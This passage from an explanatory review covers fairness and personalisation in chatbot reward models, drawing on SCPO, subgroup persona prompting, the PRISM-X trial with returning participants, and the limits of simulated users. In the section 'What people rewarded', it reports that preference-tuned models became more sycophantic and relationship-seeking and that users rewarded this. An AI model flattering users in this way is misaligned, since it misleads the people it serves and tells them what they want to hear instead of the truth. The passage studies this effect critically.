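| OpenAssistant, no country data | 58.6% | 51.6% (Mexico) | 12.4 |
| OpenAssistant, ordinary training on each country | 62.1% | 59.9% (Australia) | 6.0 |
| OpenAssistant, SCPO with tuned settings | 63.4% | 59.9% (Chile) | 8.0 |
| Tülu 3, no country data | 62.6% | 51.6% (Mexico) | 17.2 |
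| Tülu 3, ordinary training on each country | 62.9% | 52.2% (Mexico) | 17.4 |
| Tülu 3, SCPO with weighting only | 63.0% | 52.7% (Mexico) | 14.3 |

With the weaker starting model, country data raised the average by 4 to 5 points and cut the gap by roughly half or slightly less. With the stronger one, the average rose by less than half a point, and Mexico's score stayed near 50%. SCPO narrowed the gap with the stronger model, but more than half of the change came from a lower score for Canada, the best-served country.

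The paper's largest gain over ordinary training, about 7 points, was for Mexico with the OpenAssistant model. Mexico's published percentages are consistent with a test set of 122 pairs, probably from a handful of people. The margins of error reflect only variation between repeated training runs, so they don't account for chance in which people were included in the test set.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on country, because any PRISM data might improve an old reward model's predictions for PRISM participants. A good control would test the Canadian model on Mexicans and the Mexican model on Canadians. If each model did as well on the other country's participants as on its own, the country label would add nothing.

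The weighting raises a fairness problem. On pairs where a country's raters disagreed with the reference, Oh and colleagues found that the country models agreed with the raters 27% of the time after ordinary training from the OpenAssistant model and 18% after training with SCPO's weighting alone. The researchers intend this drop, because some extreme disagreements involve broken text or abusive language, and a model trained only on disagreements did worse than chance on the full test. But the formula uses a model of mainstream taste to determine how much a country's raters may differ from the mainstream, and it can't distinguish a careless rating from a firmly held minority view.

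### Age and ethnicity together

A country-level model can't show what happens to smaller groups inside the country. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in Singapore in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, using language models rather than reward models. They asked each model to answer 214 questions from the World Values Survey as a typical member of a group, such as Chinese Buddhists, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the group's most common answer. The survey covered 2,012 people.

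Seven open models were trained on 50 groups, then tested on 48 new combinations of age, ethnicity and religion. Training raised their average accuracy on these combinations from 45.0% to 62.4%, so the models could partly predict a combination from its components. GPT-4.1 scored 57.4% without this training. This approach could help with intersectional groups that are too small to train on.

The effect on gaps between groups depends on the measure used. These figures are averages over the models and compare 13 groups defined by age and ethnicity. The error is the distance between the predicted and correct answers, as a percentage of the scale.

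| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 48.9% (Chinese, 16–24) | 67.7% (Chinese, 25–34) |
| Lowest accuracy | 38.1% (Malay, 35–44) | 55.2% (Malay, 55–64) |
| Accuracy gap, in points | 10.8 | 12.5 |
| Accuracy gap, relative to the highest | 22% | 18% |
| Error gap, in points | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| Error gap, relative to the largest error | 26% | 33% |

Tan and colleagues measure relative gaps between groups and conclude that training made accuracy more equal and the size of errors less equal. Both conclusions reverse if the gaps are measured in percentage points. Every group improved, but Malays aged 55 to 64, the second-worst served group before training, gained the least accuracy. The training data had the same number of questions for every group, so equal representation was not enough to produce equal gains.

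Some of the remaining gap could come from the survey's small samples of Malay and Indian people. Those groups contain 37 to 56 people each in this comparison, while the Chinese groups contain 113 to 307. With 40 people and ten possible answers, an answer can easily be the most common by chance. The researchers found that the top answer led by as wide a margin in small groups as in large ones, but the same margin is less reliable in a smaller group.

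### How conditioning could entrench a gap

A group-conditioned model can fix some errors but introduce others, because it treats every member of a group as its average member. In the two-group example, it ranks answer 2 first for the whole minority. If tastes are fixed, one minority member in five always prefers answer 1. The pooled model ranked every such pair correctly for those people, while the group-conditioned model ranks every one wrongly, even though it is much more accurate for the minority overall.

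A demographic label can also introduce a stereotype that doesn't fit even the group's average member. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* compared 23 language models' ratings of texts with those of real annotators, before and after adding a demographic profile to the prompt. Black annotators rated comments as slightly more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a Black profile raised the ratings of instruction-tuned models by 0.080. Women hardly differed from the average (0.003), yet a female profile raised these models' ratings by 0.039. Of the profiles tested, that of a Black woman moved the models' offensiveness ratings furthest from those of annotators who fit it.

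These models received a label but none of the group's choices, so they could rely only on their earlier training. A reward model trained on the group's choices can learn how the group actually differs, and one that uses an individual's choices can learn when that person differs from the group. The results of *Beyond Demographics* also favour personalised models over group-conditioned ones wherever enough choices are available.

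Chatbots rarely have data on their users' religion or ethnicity, so a system that depends on such labels has to ask users or guess. Guessing works badly for small groups. If a group makes up 2% of users and a classifier identifies both members and non-members correctly 90% of the time, about 84% of the people it labels as members don't belong to the group. They would get answers chosen for members, perhaps because of a stereotype about how members write.

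PAFO avoids the guess because its final model takes no group label. The model can still use group information, since a user embedding can encode religion or politics even if nobody intended it to. Gârbacea warns that ordinary preferences about style and content can reveal health, finances or sexual orientation, and proposes that users be able to inspect, correct and delete their profiles. An embedding is hard to inspect because it is only a list of numbers, but an auditor could at least try to predict sensitive attributes from the embeddings of volunteers who have disclosed those attributes.

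Small groups also have too few choices to train a reliable model alone, but a model that relies heavily on everyone else's choices will drift back towards the majority's tastes. PAFO and SCPO start from a shared model and then specialise it, which is a sensible compromise. But the Mexican results with Tülu 3 show that this approach sometimes barely helps a group, and a developer who sees only the improved average might think the problem is solved.

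The last worry is that conditioning fixes today's categories and tastes in place. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that national averages can hide minorities within a country. Tan and colleagues make a similar point about training on a group's most common answer, which leaves out everyone who gave another one. There could also be a feedback loop. If a chatbot shows religious users only answers that its reward model predicts religious users will like, the next reward model will learn from choices among those answers, which can't show that the users would now prefer something else.

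Gârbacea takes this risk seriously but argues that a single model for everyone also narrows what people say, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Developers could re-estimate clusters regularly and sometimes show answers that the user's own reward model would not have picked. None of the experiments described here ran long enough to measure lock-in. They also relied on simulated users or on choices and survey answers recorded in advance, whereas PRISM-X brought people back to judge models tuned to them.

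## A trial with the people the models were tuned to

In September 2025, almost two years after PRISM, Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited its participants back for a second experiment, PRISM-X. The 530 who returned, about a third of the original 1,500, were born in 52 countries. Each of them talked with four language models without knowing which was which. One of the models had been tuned on that person's ratings from 2023.

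The share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025. But when participants reread the description of an ideal AI they had written for PRISM, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. The old ratings were therefore a reasonable basis for tuning.

### Four models side by side

The generic model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with no further training. The pool-tuned model was the same model after DPO training on all the PRISM participants' choices. The individually tuned model learned from the same choices, but with a user embedding for each person. The embeddings draw on ten clusters of taste shared by all users, so the personalisation is fairly coarse.

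The prompted model had no extra training, only instructions containing facts about the person. For half the participants, these were demographic details such as age, gender and education. For the other half, the researchers added the person's description of an ideal AI and a GPT-4o summary of their past choices. They also split participants between the 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 70-billion-parameter version.

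Each participant completed four rounds, one for each of PRISM's three kinds of conversation and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote one prompt, saw an answer of about 50 words from each model, and picked their favorite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription, up to $10.

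| | Individually tuned | Pool-tuned | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked after the first answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of being ranked first, relative to the generic model | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rating, relative to the generic model | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly price, relative to the generic model | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the other two, and the pattern held in all four kinds of conversation. The advantage was moderate, since one person's ratings typically varied by about 22 points for reasons unrelated to the model. In head-to-head rankings, the individually tuned model beat the generic one 59% of the time.

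Tuning to the individual added little over tuning to the pool. The pool-tuned model had three-quarters of the individually tuned model's advantage in ratings, and the individually tuned model ranked higher only 51% of the time. The remaining 1.5-point difference in ratings was statistically significant, but the difference in rankings was not.

Even 1.5 points may overstate the gap between the tuned models. Technical errors affected about 7% of conversations, and the pool-tuned model had the most. An error on the first reply lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the gap shrank to 0.7 points when they dropped every round with an error, and to 0.4 when they dropped every participant who had seen one.

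Length explains part of the tuned models' success. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one, and each extra 100 characters raised the odds of being picked by 57%. After an adjustment for length, both tuned models had the same odds of being ranked first, 1.19 times those of the generic model. (The adjustment may remove too much, because people also talk longer with a model they like.)

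The benefit of individual tuning is the difference between the individually tuned model and the pool-tuned one, and after the adjustment it is visible mainly in the choice of first answer. Kirk, Liu and colleagues see the individually tuned model's remaining lead over the generic model as a sign that individual tuning does more than lengthen answers, but the pool-tuned model also kept a lead over the generic model in rankings and ratings.

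### Broader data or more information about the user

These results favour training on many people's choices first, before building a separate model of each user. They don't show that the pool has to be diverse, because no model in the trial learned from a narrow one, such as American participants only. It is therefore unclear how much the breadth of PRISM contributed. The researchers had expected that training on people who want contradictory things might make the model worse for each of them, but they report no such decline. Measuring it would also require a model tuned on a more uniform pool.

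The trial didn't include a model trained with the rater's group as an input either. The closest comparison is a model prompted with demographic details, and participants liked the prompted models less than a model with no information about them. Adding the personal profile to the demographics made almost no difference. In the researchers' regression, the demographics-only prompt scored 0.9 points lower than the prompt with both, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 points lower to 1.9 points higher. A footnote gives average ratings of 52 and 59 for the two prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the regression. The larger Llama scored 6 points lower than the smaller one.

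Much of the penalty for prompting came from shorter answers. Kirk, Liu and colleagues also warn that they used fairly small models and did not optimise the prompts, so a leading chatbot with a good memory system might do better.

Participants also picked the answer that felt most personalised to them. Compared with the generic model, the odds of being picked were 1.5 times as high for the pool-tuned model, which had no information about the person, but only 0.8 times as high for the prompted model, which had the person's details. Participants chose the same answer as their favourite and as the most personalised 79% of the time, so a developer who asks users whether a chatbot feels personal may mostly learn whether they like it.

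Individual tuning may have added so little for several reasons. People's tastes in short answers may be similar. The prompt may already reveal much of what a user wants, as the researchers suggest. Or PRISM may contain too few choices per person for the training to find what is distinctive about anyone.

An average gain of 1.5 points could also come from one person in ten gaining 15 points while nobody else gains anything. In simulated tests, some personalised reward models made the largest difference for users with rare tastes, but the average in PRISM-X can't show whether such users benefited.

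The paper breaks its results down by type of conversation, but not by age, gender, religion, ethnicity or country. A breakdown would have been possible for the larger groups, though not very precise. With all 530 people, the difference in ratings between the two tuned models has a standard error of about 0.7 points. For the 50 Black participants it would be about 2.2, so only a difference of more than 4 points would be distinguishable from chance. For the eight Muslims, the difference would have to be about 11 points.

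PRISM-X also tests policies trained with DPO, so there is no separate reward model whose agreement rate an auditor could compare across groups. Information about the user might make a reward model much better at predicting individual choices and still lead to a policy that people hardly prefer, for instance because answers limited to 50 words leave little room for differences in taste. A small gain in prediction could also lead to a policy that people clearly prefer, since policy training magnifies differences in scores.

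### What people rewarded

The researchers had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Compared with the generic and prompted models, the tuned ones scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, such as claiming shared experiences or acting like a friend. They also scored 0.46 points higher on specificity and slightly lower on willingness to take a position.

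With length held constant, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 higher for each point of sycophancy and 1.1 higher for each point of relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the change in each trait suggests that sycophancy and relationship-seeking together account for just under 2 points of the tuned models' 7-point advantage over the other two. Greater specificity accounts for slightly more than 2 points and extra length for slightly less. These are correlations, so the split is only approximate.

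A fairness audit that compares agreement rates counts a preference for flattery like any other preference. A reward model that learned to favour flattering answers could therefore agree equally often with every group while training a policy that misleads all of them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues are also concerned about repetition, because in 2025 people again rewarded the traits that tuning on their 2023 ratings had amplified. The study did not measure long-term effects on users.

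After the conversations, participants rated six sources of information a chatbot could use to personalise its answers. Each score averages their ratings of usefulness, control and comfort on a 100-point scale.

| Source of information | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Preferences the user has written down | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
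| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Physical reactions, such as facial expressions | 36 |

People preferred to be asked for their preferences rather than have them inferred. The first two sources, which require the user's active input, averaged 74, and the other four averaged 52. The researchers included demographics in the other four, although a chatbot could ask for them. A group-conditioned model therefore depends on information that users are less willing to share than the ratings a personalised model can learn from.

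### Replacing the participants with a language model

Kirk, Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with simulated users. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, self-description and stated preferences, and told it to act as that person. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four conversations the real person had held. In the other, it first held its own conversations with the four models.

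Averaged over everyone, the simulated users' estimates of the models' popularity correlated with the human results at 0.98 or above, though a high correlation is easy to get with only four models. But the simulated users that read the real conversations ranked the pool-tuned model first and the individually tuned one second, so a developer relying on them would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the human results about whether individual tuning helped.

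The simulated users did much worse at predicting what a particular person preferred:

| | Pairs of models ranked as the person ranked them | Person's favourite identified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, reading the person's conversations | 61% | 40% |
| Simulated user, holding its own conversations | 56% | 32% |
| The person's own ratings | about 79% | 69% |
| Guessing at random | 50% | 25% |

The first column converts the paper's rank correlations into agreement rates. The third row is a realistic upper limit because it compares each person's ratings with the ranking they gave in the same round. A forecaster who always named the individually tuned model would have been right about 31% of the time, almost as often as the simulated users who held their own conversations.

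Some of the errors were unrelated to taste. The simulated users ranked the model listed first as best 45% of the time and the one listed last only 7% of the time, while real people only slightly preferred the last position. The simulated users also wrote more polished and flattering messages, repeated details from their profiles, and resembled each other more than real people did.

Simulated users favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income, while only real people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. This is a particular problem for fairness research because political and religious groups might well want different answers on the subjects the simulated users left out.

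In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four language models answer survey questions as people with given demographics. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Differences between groups were two to four times too large in the models' answers, and more capable models did no better. The models answered each question for only about 100 people. A sample that small would exaggerate group differences somewhat by chance, but not by that much.

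Simulation can also erase differences. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports that on half the questions tested, models produced the same view whatever demographic profile they were given. So an auditor can't correct simulated gaps by assuming they are always too large.

A simulation can be more accurate for some groups than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones who asked an AI agent to change or return online orders. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who spoke standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Language. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points, though only 22 of them spoke African American Language.

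The simulated customers had no dialect or age, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which the agent succeeded with them 50% of the time on average. So the simulation was about right on average for the first group, but it overestimated the agent's success with the second by 11 points. Across levels of difficulty, its typical error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who tested the agent only on simulated customers would not have seen the gap between the groups.

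These findings weaken any claim about real groups that is based only on simulated raters, including the gains for minorities in the MaxMin-RLHF, SharedRep-RLHF and PAFO experiments. PAFO's rule-based users don't have GPT-4o's bias toward the first option. But any simulated experiment can show only that a method works if people differ as the researchers assumed, not how much real groups differ or whether the method would help them.

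A developer could check simulated raters against real choices from the group they represent before relying on them. But developers lack those choices for the smallest groups, which they are most tempted to simulate.
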